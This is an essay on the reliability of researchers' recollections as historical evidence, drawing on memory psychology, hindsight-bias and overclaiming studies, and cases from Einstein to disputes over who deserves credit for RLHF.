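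Asking people whom they liked produced about the same answers as asking whom they talked to. This is a problem for historians of a small field, because an alignment researcher who lists the colleagues who shaped an idea may partly be listing friends.

People soon forget exactly when events happened. In a study that Bernard and colleagues cite, crime victims put 73% of incidents from the previous three months in the correct month, and 49% of incidents up to eleven months old. People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which psychologists call telescoping. If someone says in 2025 that a conversation took place "around 2018", it may well have happened in 2016.

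People reported public facts more accurately. When researchers asked community leaders in rural Mexico when their town got electricity, the leaders answered accurately and agreed with one another. They disagreed widely when asked what percentage of people there customarily ate eggs. Everyone in a town notices when electricity arrives, and other people will correct anyone who gets the date wrong. The release of ChatGPT was a similarly public event, so a scientist's memory that something happened before ChatGPT is probably more reliable than their memory of the month.

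People fill gaps in their memory with what usually happens. Researchers stopped customers leaving restaurants and asked what the waiters had been wearing. The customers' answers agreed quite well, although the restaurants had only waitresses. Customers also gave more detail about the music in restaurants that had no music than in those that did. The questions implied that there was something to describe, so people described it. Vivid detail is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. The result also counts against leading questions, like the one that had Patel crediting Gwern Branwen with an idea moments after a guest suggested it.

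In a related, unpublished experiment, people who had attended a talk in an unfamiliar room were asked what colour the chalkboard was. It was blue, unlike every other board on campus, but most people said green. When the interviewer pressed them, most of those who had said green quickly backed down, while those who had said blue stuck to their answer. Bernard and colleagues suggest that an answer is more likely to be right if the person sticks to it when challenged. Historians should apply this cautiously, because a founder who has told a story many times may stick to it even if it is wrong.

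Several people may agree because they saw the same thing or because they share the same assumptions about what must have happened, so their agreement is not conclusive. Still, groups can know things that individuals do not. In the communication experiments, individuals could not say whom they had talked to, but together they could identify the most popular people in the network.

Bernard and colleagues summed up the literature by saying that about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way. People often quote that figure, but it averages very different things, from what teenagers ate yesterday to whether adults had voted. Most of the events were also routine, such as phone calls, which people have little reason to remember.

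### Whose idea was it?

People can remember an idea perfectly and still credit it to the wrong person, which is called a source-monitoring error. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the theory that most psychologists now use. According to this theory, we work out where a memory came from using clues in the memory, rather than retrieving a stored record of its source. These clues include how much of the scene we can picture and whether we recall the effort of thinking the idea through. Errors can occur when the clues are thin or misleading. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of telling a joke to the person who told it to you.

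In cryptomnesia, someone mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, found source monitoring to be the most plausible explanation.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard experiment in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category, such as kinds of sport. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and after that to produce examples nobody had mentioned. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives the error rate as 3 to 9 percent. The Marginalian (2014), quoting a psychologist's summary, reports that 75 percent of the students claimed at least one of somebody else's examples when recalling their own, and 70 percent repeated at least one old example when trying to produce new ones.

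These figures are compatible because they measure different things. If a person gives 16 answers and each has an independent 7% chance of being someone else's, there is about a 69% chance that at least one will be. So nearly everybody makes this mistake sometimes, though any particular claim is still probably right. The lower figure is more relevant to a historian studying one idea.

The rate of unconscious plagiarism depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer partner to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarized substantially more than participants in Brown and Murphy's experiment. Both experiments required participants to give a set number of answers, which probably led some to guess. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) dropped this requirement in most of its experiments and still found errors.

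Hollins and colleagues also noticed that almost all earlier studies had asked people to recall only their own ideas, which can reveal when they claim someone else's idea but not when they credit someone else with theirs. So the researchers put people in pairs, had them take turns naming things like fruit or kitchen utensils, and then asked some to recall their own answers and others to recall their partner's. After a day and again after a week, those recalling their partner's answers made about twice as many source errors. This was mostly because people remembered their own ideas better, so those came to mind and ended up in the partner's list.

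In a follow-up, participants sorted the ideas they remembered into two columns, one for their own and one for their partner's. After a day, they had put 6.3% of their own ideas in the partner's column and 9.4% of the partner's ideas in their own. After a week, the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. Both error rates more than doubled with the longer delay, and the effect of delay was statistically reliable. The difference between the two kinds of error was not.

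Scientists can be mistaken even when they have good reason to credit someone else. For example, a researcher may say that a colleague suggested the crucial experiment when the colleague only agreed to it. An account that credits someone else is therefore not necessarily more reliable than one in which scientists credit themselves.

But unlike people naming fruit, researchers spend months developing ideas that came from someone else, which makes them more likely to claim those ideas as their own. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead had participants think up ideas in a group and later imagine and rate some of them, improve others, and only hear others again. Participants were more likely to claim an idea afterwards if they had improved it. Hollins and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people credited their own ideas to others more often than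 they claimed others' ideas if they had left the ideas alone, but did the reverse if they had worked on improving them.

A doctoral student who has spent a year making a supervisor's suggestion work may later remember the idea as their own. The student remembers putting a lot of effort into it, and people use such memories to decide whether an idea was theirs. The same student might still be an excellent witness to every stage after the initial suggestion.

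### Authors who answered the same form twice

Most of these experiments used students and trivial material. *Reliability of disclosure forms of authors' contributions* (Ilakovac, Fister and colleagues, 2007) covers working researchers and their own recent papers, with a sample of 201 articles by 919 authors submitted to the *Croatian Medical Journal* in 2001 and 2002. The corresponding author of each article ticked on a form which of eleven contributions each author had made. Four to six weeks later, every author, including the corresponding author, received the same form to complete about their own contributions.

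Of the corresponding authors, 69.7% changed at least one answer about their own contribution. Because there were eleven boxes, a low rate of change in each could produce this figure. If each box had an independent 10% chance of changing, 69% of people would change at least one. The individual answers are more informative. On whether they had drafted the article, 20.4% changed their answer, but only 4% (8 of 201) did so on whether they had helped to conceive and design the study.

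That is encouraging for historians, who care most about conception. But an author can give the same wrong answer twice, and there was no independent record of who had done what. "Conception and design" is also so broad that nearly any lead author could tick it, and a tick doesn't show who had the idea first or who talked whom out of a worse one.

Corresponding authors and their co-authors also disagreed about what the co-authors had contributed. They differed on at least one item in 69.4% of cases, and co-authors ticked more boxes for themselves than the corresponding authors had ticked for them. Ilakovac and colleagues doubted that forgetting was the main reason, since the work was recent and important to the people involved. They thought people had more likely edited their answers to look good. Part of the gap may also be overclaiming, the tendency for members' claimed shares of joint work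 to add up to more than the whole.

### Why these percentages do not carry over

The figures of 9%, 22% and "about half" can't simply be applied to a scientist's memory of their best-known work. We should expect scientists to do better in some respects, because discovering a method matters more to them than naming a kitchen utensil would, and they will have thought about it many times since. They also have papers and emails to remind them, and colleagues who will object if they get it badly wrong.

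Other differences suggest that scientists' memories may be less accurate than the laboratory results imply. The laboratory delays ran from minutes to weeks, while interviews about alignment research often take place five or ten years after the work. Retelling a story helps people remember it, but it also preserves any mistake in the first telling. The experimenters could list every possible source, but a researcher may hear the same suggestion from four people at a conference and read it in two papers, so the idea may have no single source.

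Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so we can use the experiments to learn which mistakes to look for in expert testimony, but not to estimate its error rate. To find out whether eminent scientists make these mistakes, we need cases where someone later found documents to check their accounts against.

### Einstein and the experiment he forgot

In 1887 the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light, but found no effect of the expected size. Textbooks often say that Einstein developed special relativity in 1905 to explain this result. Historians have examined this lineage claim more closely than almost any other in physics.

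Einstein gave different answers about when he learned of the Michelson–Morley experiment. In 1950 he told the physicist Robert Shankland that he had learned of it from the writings of Hendrik Lorentz, but only after 1905, since otherwise he would have mentioned it in his paper. When Shankland asked again in 1952, Einstein was no longer sure. He now thought that he had known of the result before 1905, partly through Lorentz, and had simply assumed it was true. In a 1954 letter he wrote that he did not remember whether he had known of it when he wrote the paper.

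Einstein also made an earlier statement, in a 1922 lecture in Kyoto. In a published English translation, he says he came across Michelson's result as a student. But he spoke in German without a script, the surviving text is a listener's account in Japanese, and scholars disagree about how to translate the crucial passage.

In September 1899, Einstein wrote to Mileva Marić, his fellow student and later his wife, that he had read an interesting paper by Wilhelm Wien. Wien's 1898 paper described the Michelson–Morley experiment among others. The historian John Stachel, the first editor of Einstein's collected papers, drew attention to this evidence in *Einstein and Ether Drift Experiments* (1987). It shows that Einstein almost certainly knew of the result at least five years before his paper on relativity, and that what he first told Shankland was wrong.

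His reason for the wrong answer, "Otherwise I would have mentioned it," is an inference from what he thought he would have done, not a memory of 1905. It is the kind of reconstruction that Nisbett and Wilson described. It also sounds convincing, and without the letters we might well have accepted it.

Einstein told Shankland that Michelson's experiment had influenced him less than the apparent shift of the stars as the Earth moves and Fizeau's measurements of light in moving water. In 1954 he again said that Michelson's result had no considerable influence on him. Gerald Holton weighed the known statements in *Einstein, Michelson, and the "Crucial" Experiment* (1969) and concluded that the experiment's role had been small and indirect. The letters that surfaced later correct Einstein's account of his exposure to the experiment, but they do little to weaken Holton's conclusion, because Einstein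 could have read about the result without basing his theory on it.

Documents show that Einstein was wrong about whether he had come across the result by 1905. He was fairly consistent about its importance, but that doesn't mean he was right, and documents mostly can't settle the question. Still, a historian who rejected all his testimony because of the mistake about 1905 would lose the best evidence of which experiments he thought about.

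### Notebooks, letters and physicists' memories

Frederic Holmes had an unusually good opportunity to check a scientist's memory. The biochemist Hans Krebs, who worked out how the liver makes urea and later how cells get energy from food, had kept his laboratory notebooks. In the last years of Krebs's life, Holmes went through the notebooks with him and used them and the conversations in a two-volume biography.

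According to the notebooks from the urea work, Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit tested one substance after another from the summer of 1931. In November they found that a substance called ornithine made liver tissue produce much more urea. Krebs needed months more to explain that ornithine was used up and regenerated in a cycle. People usually describe the discovery as that insight alone. Krebs remembered the problem, the method and the main result, but the day-by-day order is known mainly from the notebooks.

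Krebs's notebooks record what he measured and when, but seldom why he chose a particular substance on a particular day. Holmes still had to ask Krebs for his reasons, and explanations given decades later could easily have been reconstructions. When Krebs gave a reason after seeing a notebook entry, he might have been remembering it or working out a plausible one, and often neither man could have known which.

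Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, faced the problem on a larger scale in the early 1960s, when he led a project on the origins of quantum physics. His team interviewed roughly a hundred people, many of them forty or more years after the events. The team also collected letters and manuscripts, and the project is of lasting value because it has both the interviews and the documents.

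Niels Bohr's letters are consistent with his account of how he developed his model of the atom, though the account might sound embellished. Bohr liked to say that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw Balmer's formula, a simple rule for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. John Heilbron and Kuhn compared his recollections with his correspondence in *The Genesis of the Bohr Atom* (1969). On 31 January 1913, Bohr wrote to Ernest Rutherford that his work did not deal with the lines of the visible spectrum. On 6 March he sent Rutherford a paper that explained them.

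The letters therefore support Bohr's memory of the order of events and of how sudden the change was, since it took about five weeks at most. They don't show whether he had never seen the formula before. It was well known, and he could have seen it as a student and forgotten it because he had no use for it. Einstein's case makes that plausible. People seem to remember the encounter that mattered as the first one.

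Lillian Hoddeson, a historian who interviewed physicists about the transistor and the atomic bomb, discussed such disagreements in *The Conflict of Memories and Documents* (2006). Documents can mislead too. A notebook entry may have been written days later, and the minutes of a meeting may record the decision but omit the argument that nearly reversed it. A document is most useful for checking a memory when it was written for a purpose unrelated to the dispute. When Einstein told Marić about his reading, for example, he had no idea that anyone would care whether he knew about Michelson.

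### The perceptrons controversy

A well-studied case in AI is the history of the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about what such machines could not compute. For years afterwards, researchers told a simple story in which the proofs showed that neural networks were a dead end and the field sensibly moved on.

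Mikel Olazaran interviewed participants from both sides of the controversy and compared their accounts with papers from the period. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he argued that the proofs in *Perceptrons* had not settled the question by themselves. They applied to particular kinds of network, and researchers at the time disagreed about what they implied for more complicated ones. The view that the book had settled the question spread as a rival approach based on manipulating symbols gained funding and authority.

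After neural networks came back in the 1980s, a new version of their history became popular, in which Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* had unfairly killed a promising line of research. Minsky and Papert replied in the 1988 edition that progress had nearly stopped before they published, because the field lacked adequate theory.

Some of the leading neural-network groups had turned to other work by the mid-1960s, which supports Minsky and Papert's account of the order of events. But drafts of their arguments had circulated before 1969, so we can't use the book's publication date to tell when their influence began. Participants' memories also can't establish whether neural networks would have recovered sooner without the book.

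This controversy could have arisen even if everyone involved had a good memory. The participants mostly agreed that the book contained correct proofs and that funding for neural networks fell, but they disagreed about what had caused what. The accepted answer changed after the technology started working. Alignment researchers who are asked today why language models succeeded are in much the same position.

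### Which parts of an account hold up?

The errors fall into several kinds, and each affects a different part of what a witness says.

| Part of the account | Usual error | How far to trust memory alone |
|---|---|---|
| What the person worked on | Small roles and routine steps drop out | Fairly far; only 4% in the study by Ilakovac and colleagues changed their answer on conception and design |
| Whether they had met an idea | Forgetting an early encounter, as Einstein did | "Yes" with details is useful; "no" is weak |
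| Dates | Wrong month or year, often too recent | Not far, unless tied to a public event |
| Order of events | Long searches shrink into one insight | Moderately for major turning points, poorly for the steps between |
| Who supplied the idea | Credit moves in both directions, and towards whoever developed it | Not far without a record from the time |
| What prompted it, and why they pursued it | A plausible cause replaces one they missed | Useful as a lead; weak as proof that nothing else mattered |
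| Atmosphere | Present feelings colour past ones | Hard to say, because there is seldom anything to compare it with |

*On the "Remembrance of Things Past"* compared what 18-year-olds said about their earlier lives with records that researchers had kept on them since birth, including changes of address, injuries, reading ability and delinquency. Agreement was lowest for subjective psychological states and for what family life had been like. This is especially troublesome for historians, because motive and atmosphere are what they most want to learn about from an interview.

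Those were memories of childhood, and adults may remember their careers more accurately. Still, someone who recalls that everyone at a laboratory in 2017 was worried about advanced AI is combining a memory of their own mood with a guess about other people's. A worried email from 2017 would be better evidence of how its author felt, but it wouldn't show how colleagues who never wrote one felt.

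## How does knowing the outcome change the story?

People who tell the history of alignment research today know that ChatGPT succeeded, which the people who did the early work didn't know at the time. Once we know an outcome, we tend to overstate how foreseeable it was, or how far we foresaw it ourselves. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Ordinary forgetting can distort a memory in any direction, but hindsight bias mostly shifts it towards what happened.

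### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about. One such event was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 soldiers, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

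One group read only this description and estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same text plus a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. The sentence was false for three of these groups.

Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read a false report that the Gurkas had won also gave that outcome a higher chance, 38% compared with 21% among those who read no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and the reported outcome seemed more likely every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, though few students called it certain.

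He also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. These ratings may matter more to a historian of research than the probabilities do, because making a lineage claim means deciding which earlier facts were important. A researcher may come to see a talk they heard in 2016 as a turning point only because a project that resembled it did well.

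In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and they overshot by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. So an interviewer who asks a researcher to forget about ChatGPT for a moment, or to say what colleagues thought in 2018, probably won't remove much of the bias.

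Raising an estimate of how likely an event was can be justified after it happens. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If the first four draws produce two of each and the fifth is blue, it is reasonable to conclude that blue was a little more likely than it had seemed. Similarly, anyone who thinks better of RLHF now than in 2018 may have learned something, but the error is to believe that they or their colleagues already held that higher opinion in 2018.

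### How large is the effect?

Knowing the outcome has a modest effect on people's estimates, on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of those who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

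An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That is roughly 0.35 standard deviations, close to the other review's estimate. Both reviews found larger effects in studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. The effect on a researcher's memory of a real project could therefore be smaller than average, although the researcher also cares much more about the answer.

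Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, succeeded with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, while two from 2024 and 2025 failed, though results from smaller projects in a database like this can easily differ. The 95 studies in the meta-analysis are still good reason to think the bias exists, but Fischhoff's exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

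Guilbault and colleagues also found that studies in which experimenters tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, are more hopeful about having people consider other explanations for the outcome. An interviewer could try this by asking what else might have made ChatGPT popular before asking where RLHF came from.

### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

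Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three effects. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believe that the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe that they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs admit that the evidence for separating these effects is still thin, but the distinction helps historians because each needs a different check. A dated text can show what somebody forecast, but not that the outcome was inevitable. To judge whether it was foreseeable, we would want to know what other well-informed people expected at the time.

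In 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After two weeks, 67% of the students mostly remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Interviews about early RLHF usually take place years after the work, and most concern something that did happen.

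In *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989), the psychologist Michael Ross argued that people reconstruct a past attitude by starting from their present one and asking whether they have reason to think they used to feel differently. The answer depends on their own theory of how they have changed. People who think their opinions are stable remember a past that is too much like the present, and people who believe they have changed remember too large a change. In an earlier experiment by Ross and Michael Conway, students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, although the course had not improved their grades.

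The students who misremembered their views on busing thought their views had changed less than they had. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake or the opposite one. Christiano's essay begins with views that he held in 2015 and says he still holds, so he sees himself as consistent. Another researcher might say they dismissed AI risk until *Superintelligence* changed their mind, and might remember being more dismissive than they were. The book would then get too much credit, even if it did have some effect.

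An outcome seems to feel inevitable largely because people have a good explanation for it. According to Roese and Vohs, an outcome feels more inevitable when a simple causal story leads up to it, and a surprising outcome can produce more hindsight bias once people have explained the surprise. ChatGPT surprised many people, but they could easily explain it by saying that GPT-3 had existed since 2020 and OpenAI then added RLHF. Roese and Vohs also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who pointed out that people can appreciate how many causes will interact in the future, but when they look back they focus on one outcome and trace it to one or a few causes.

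People do remember some of their earlier doubts, though. In *Hindsight bias redefined*, Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) found that participants who looked back on their forecasts were well aware that they had been uncertain. So when a researcher says "we had no idea whether this would work", we shouldn't dismiss it as modesty.

### What did Christiano and Habryka think before ChatGPT?

The comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* show how hard it is to recover beliefs from even a year or two earlier. Habryka wrote that he had been arguing with people about RLHF for two years, including in a few conversations with Christiano. As he remembered it, the main disagreement was about whether RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely because, if RLHF were so valuable, more people who wanted capable systems would already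 be working on it.

Habryka's other complaint was that people had said the work might not happen without them. Christiano replied that his position "was and is" that someone would do it sooner or later. He was disputing Habryka's memory of what was said about whether others would do the work, but not his memory of what was said about its commercial importance. In fact, even after ChatGPT's release, Christiano still maintained in his essay that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

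So the two men may not disagree about what Christiano used to think of RLHF's commercial value, since he apparently still thought it. Hindsight bias would more likely have led him to remember seeing ChatGPT coming. (He did have another reason to play down the effect, because he was answering critics who said that RLHF had hastened dangerous technology.)

Their memories of the other point could also both be accurate. Someone who says in 2021 that nobody else is going to do this work may mean "soon", while the listener hears "ever". Christiano denied only having thought that RLHF would *never* happen, so he could still have thought that others would take years to get round to it. Habryka was describing what a number of people had said, and it isn't clear how much of it he attributed to Christiano.

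Neither man's memory is clearly more reliable. We would expect "was and is" from someone who remembers accurately, but also from someone who assumes his views haven't changed and projects his current view onto the past. Habryka remembered warning, before ChatGPT, that RLHF would help commercialise language models. He may have done so, but hindsight bias would produce the same memory. In his favour, he said he might be misremembering, and when Reuters reported ChatGPT's record growth, he wrote that he had not expected anything so radical and raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

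Dated texts from 2015 to 2022 could settle part of the dispute. Neither man quoted any of the earlier online discussion in the exchange, so until somebody reads those threads, we have only one man's recollection against the other's. A comment from 2021 in which Christiano made the argument about commercial value would confirm that part of Habryka's memory. To settle the rest, we would need a passage in which Christiano or one of the others said when they expected someone else to develop RLHF. Finding no such passage would prove little, because some of the conversations probably took place in person.

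Christiano added a footnote to the essay long after publishing it, in response to the different ways people had read it. Anyone who cites the whole text as his view in January 2023 will therefore misdate the footnote.

Later comments provide a better record because they show what Habryka expected before he could know the result, whether or not he was right. After Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney, which behaved far worse than ChatGPT, Habryka relied on Gwern Branwen's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He took this as evidence that RLHF determined whether such a product could cover its costs. Someone replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Habryka then offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training (imitation of example answers) and no RLHF, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

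### Was RLHF inevitable, or were its first authors decisive?

ChatGPT's success can distort the history of RLHF in two opposite directions. First, it can make the method look inevitable. RLHF is easy to describe and clearly useful, so it is now hard to imagine that nobody else would have tried it. But if Christiano is right that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought even the basic version was impractical, it did not look inevitable to people well placed to try it.

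Knowing the outcome can also make the first authors look decisive. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano objected that one could tell a similar story about the existence of OpenAI, the surprising effectiveness of transformers (the type of neural network behind ChatGPT), Microsoft's willingness to invest, or Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively. If each of these had an effect that large, he argued, their sum would far exceed the total effect to be explained. His objection is not conclusive, because counterfactual effects can overlap, as in the example of the two founders. Still, his list helps counter the habit Dawes described of tracing an outcome to a single cause.

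Someone can make both mistakes at once by saying that ChatGPT was bound to succeed once RLHF existed and that RLHF existed only because of a handful of people.

People who had used the models disagreed about how much RLHF explained ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, to imitate outputs that reviewers rated highly. It trained the next, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and released it a few days before ChatGPT. One commenter had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on its release day. Another, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, saw the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Others credited the free, convenient chat window.

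These comparisons were informal, and the models differed in more than their use of RLHF. We should therefore be careful with later accounts in which people assume that RLHF made ChatGPT succeed and then ask who deserves credit for RLHF.

Christiano also observed that he and Habryka have long differed in outlook. He tends to think that underlying conditions drive technology, while Habryka tends to give chance a larger role, and they disagree in the same way about technologies other than AI. Some of the difference between their histories of RLHF may come from these general views rather than from what either of them remembers.

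### Forecasts that turned out wrong

A retrospective account is more credible when it includes forecasts its author got wrong, because people who adjust their memories to fit the outcome tend to forget their mistakes and false starts.

Christiano reports two large forecasting errors. After his first RLHF project in 2017, he planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious method, amplification, around the end of that year. He says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He also expected debate and related methods, in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, to start working in an interesting way with models the size of Curie, one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models. By his account, the models had to be roughly a hundred times larger.

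The second admission is more persuasive because it weakens Christiano's case, and someone tidying up the story, even unconsciously, would probably have left it out. He had defended early RLHF partly as preparation for methods like debate. If those methods needed much larger models, researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. He calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

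We can partly check the first admission against the rest of the essay. A plan made in mid-2017 to finish by spring 2018 allowed about ten months. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives 25 months, or mid-2019, and Christiano writes that the team completed its first language-model RLHF project in 2019. The account is therefore consistent, but all the dates come from Christiano, and a planning document from 2017 would be better evidence. Like Fischhoff and Beyth's students, he may also remember his forecasts as more accurate than they were, in which case the real errors were larger.

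Christiano's admission of these mistakes is mainly a reason to think that he did not rewrite the technical history to make his success look planned. It doesn't make the whole essay reliable. Researchers can easily admit to an optimistic schedule, since almost everyone has had one, and Christiano could be right about his schedules but wrong about what he told Habryka in 2021.

### The ideas nobody asks about

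Interviewers rarely ask people where their failed ideas came from. This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose twenty groups started projects in 2016 because they had read *Superintelligence*, and one project succeeded. A historian who interviews only that group learns that the book came before a success, but not that it also came before nineteen failures. Even if every memory in the interview is accurate, the historian will overestimate how often such reading leads to useful work.

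Lawrence Chan has written one of the rare accounts of a line of work that did not become dominant. In the summer of 2017, the year of Christiano's first RLHF project, Chan was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Many people then expected alignment to use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what people do and works out what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student there, had helped develop a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. In it, a person and a robot act together to achieve the person's goals, which the robot doesn't know at the start.

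The original version assumed that people know their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a person who is still learning theirs, as someone might have to try durian to know whether they like it. The person repeatedly suggests one of several options, the robot chooses one, and the person learns how good it was. The main result was that a robot that ignores this learning can prevent the person from ever discovering what they prefer.

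Seven years later, Chan concluded that essentially nobody in AI safety had built on the paper. By 2022 the standard approach was RLHF, which has no person acting alongside the system and doesn't explicitly model people's uncertainty about what they want. An interviewer tracing the origins of today's methods would have no reason to call him.

Chan says that the paper grew directly out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning but never mentions it, which he thinks was an overreaction to earlier reviewers. Anyone who relied on the paper's citations would miss the work that influenced it most. His account is slightly inconsistent. In his timeline, ICML rejected an early version in 2018, but he blames reviewers from ICLR, a different conference, for the missing reference. He correctly remembers posting the paper in January 2019, and the public record gives the date as 24 January.

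Chan also now takes a different view of the paper's result that a person can sometimes do better by choosing options that tell the robot what they like than by choosing whatever looks best at the moment. He notes that the paper calls this surprising, but he finds it pretty obvious. Without the 2019 text, we would have only his later opinion. He may have learned more since then, or the authors may have chosen the word to impress reviewers, but hindsight could also have made the result seem obvious.

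Knowing that an idea failed can distort its story, just as knowing that it succeeded can. Chan says that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and that researchers abandoned this kind of theory for a reason. He is probably right about the difficulty, but it may not have been as clear in 2017. That year, Christiano's prototype of RLHF with language models did not look promising enough to scale up. If his group had stopped there, he could have written a very similar explanation of why learning from human feedback never worked.

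Some researchers have not given up on assistance games, Chan's line of research. In *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues present them as a promising alternative to RLHF, though they acknowledge that researchers have tried them only in simple settings. Anca Dragan was an author of both this paper and Chan's. If assistance games succeed, interviewers will start asking people like Chan and Dragan where the idea came from, and it will help to have an account that Chan wrote when he thought the idea had failed.

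## How do credit and blame shape what people say?

Chan had little reason to exaggerate his part in a paper that hardly anyone built on. By contrast, RLHF helped produce a famous product, and several people can reasonably say they contributed. Critics also blame some of these people for speeding up a dangerous technology. The people who know most about the history of RLHF therefore have the most to gain or lose from how others tell it. That doesn't make them dishonest, since people tend to claim too much credit even when they have nothing to gain.

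### Why honest people claim more than their share

John Lennon once said he had written about 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", while Paul McCartney put his own share of the song at 80%. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, uses their quarrel to illustrate overclaiming. The total of 150% shows that at least one of them was wrong, unless they meant different things by a share, but it doesn't show which one. (Schroeder reports that most Beatles scholars blame Lennon.)

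The classic experiments are in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 1979), which opens with a problem familiar to many researchers, how two people who finish a joint project decide who should be first author. In one study, 37 married couples separately rated their responsibility for things like making breakfast, shopping and making important decisions. The two ratings added up to 103% on average, a small excess. But spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, which they would hardly have done just to look good.

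Memory explains why people overestimate their own contributions better than vanity does. People are present for everything they do themselves but miss much of what others do, so they recall their own work more easily. When Ross and Sicoly asked spouses for examples, the spouses gave about eleven of their own contributions and eight of their partner's.

Shares of the work on a research paper are harder to judge than shares of housework, because the work takes months and nobody sees all of it. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, emailed 484 people who had written 145 articles in organisational-behaviour journals, and 197 replied. Each article had three to six authors. In some teams, chosen at random, authors estimated only their own percentage of the work. In the other teams, authors first wrote down their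 co-authors' initials, thought about what each had contributed, and gave everyone a percentage.

Caruso and colleagues multiplied each answer by the number of authors to compare teams of different sizes, so someone who claimed 30% of a four-author paper scored 120%. The average score was 140% for authors who had considered only themselves and 123% for those who had considered their co-authors.

Schroeder's article presents the 140% as the sum of the authors' claims. But Caruso and colleagues warn in a footnote against comparing it with 100%, because first authors, who had probably done more, were more likely to reply than third and fourth authors. We can roughly correct for this by adding up the average claim for each author position. Among authors who considered only themselves, first authors claimed 60%, second authors 38% and third authors 30%. These add up to 128% even without a fourth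 author, so the authors probably did overclaim.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016), predicted that larger groups would overclaim more because their members have more people to overlook. They found this pattern among 699 business students. In study groups of eight or more, the shares of the work that members claimed added up to more than 140% on average. However, the students were not randomly assigned to large or small groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

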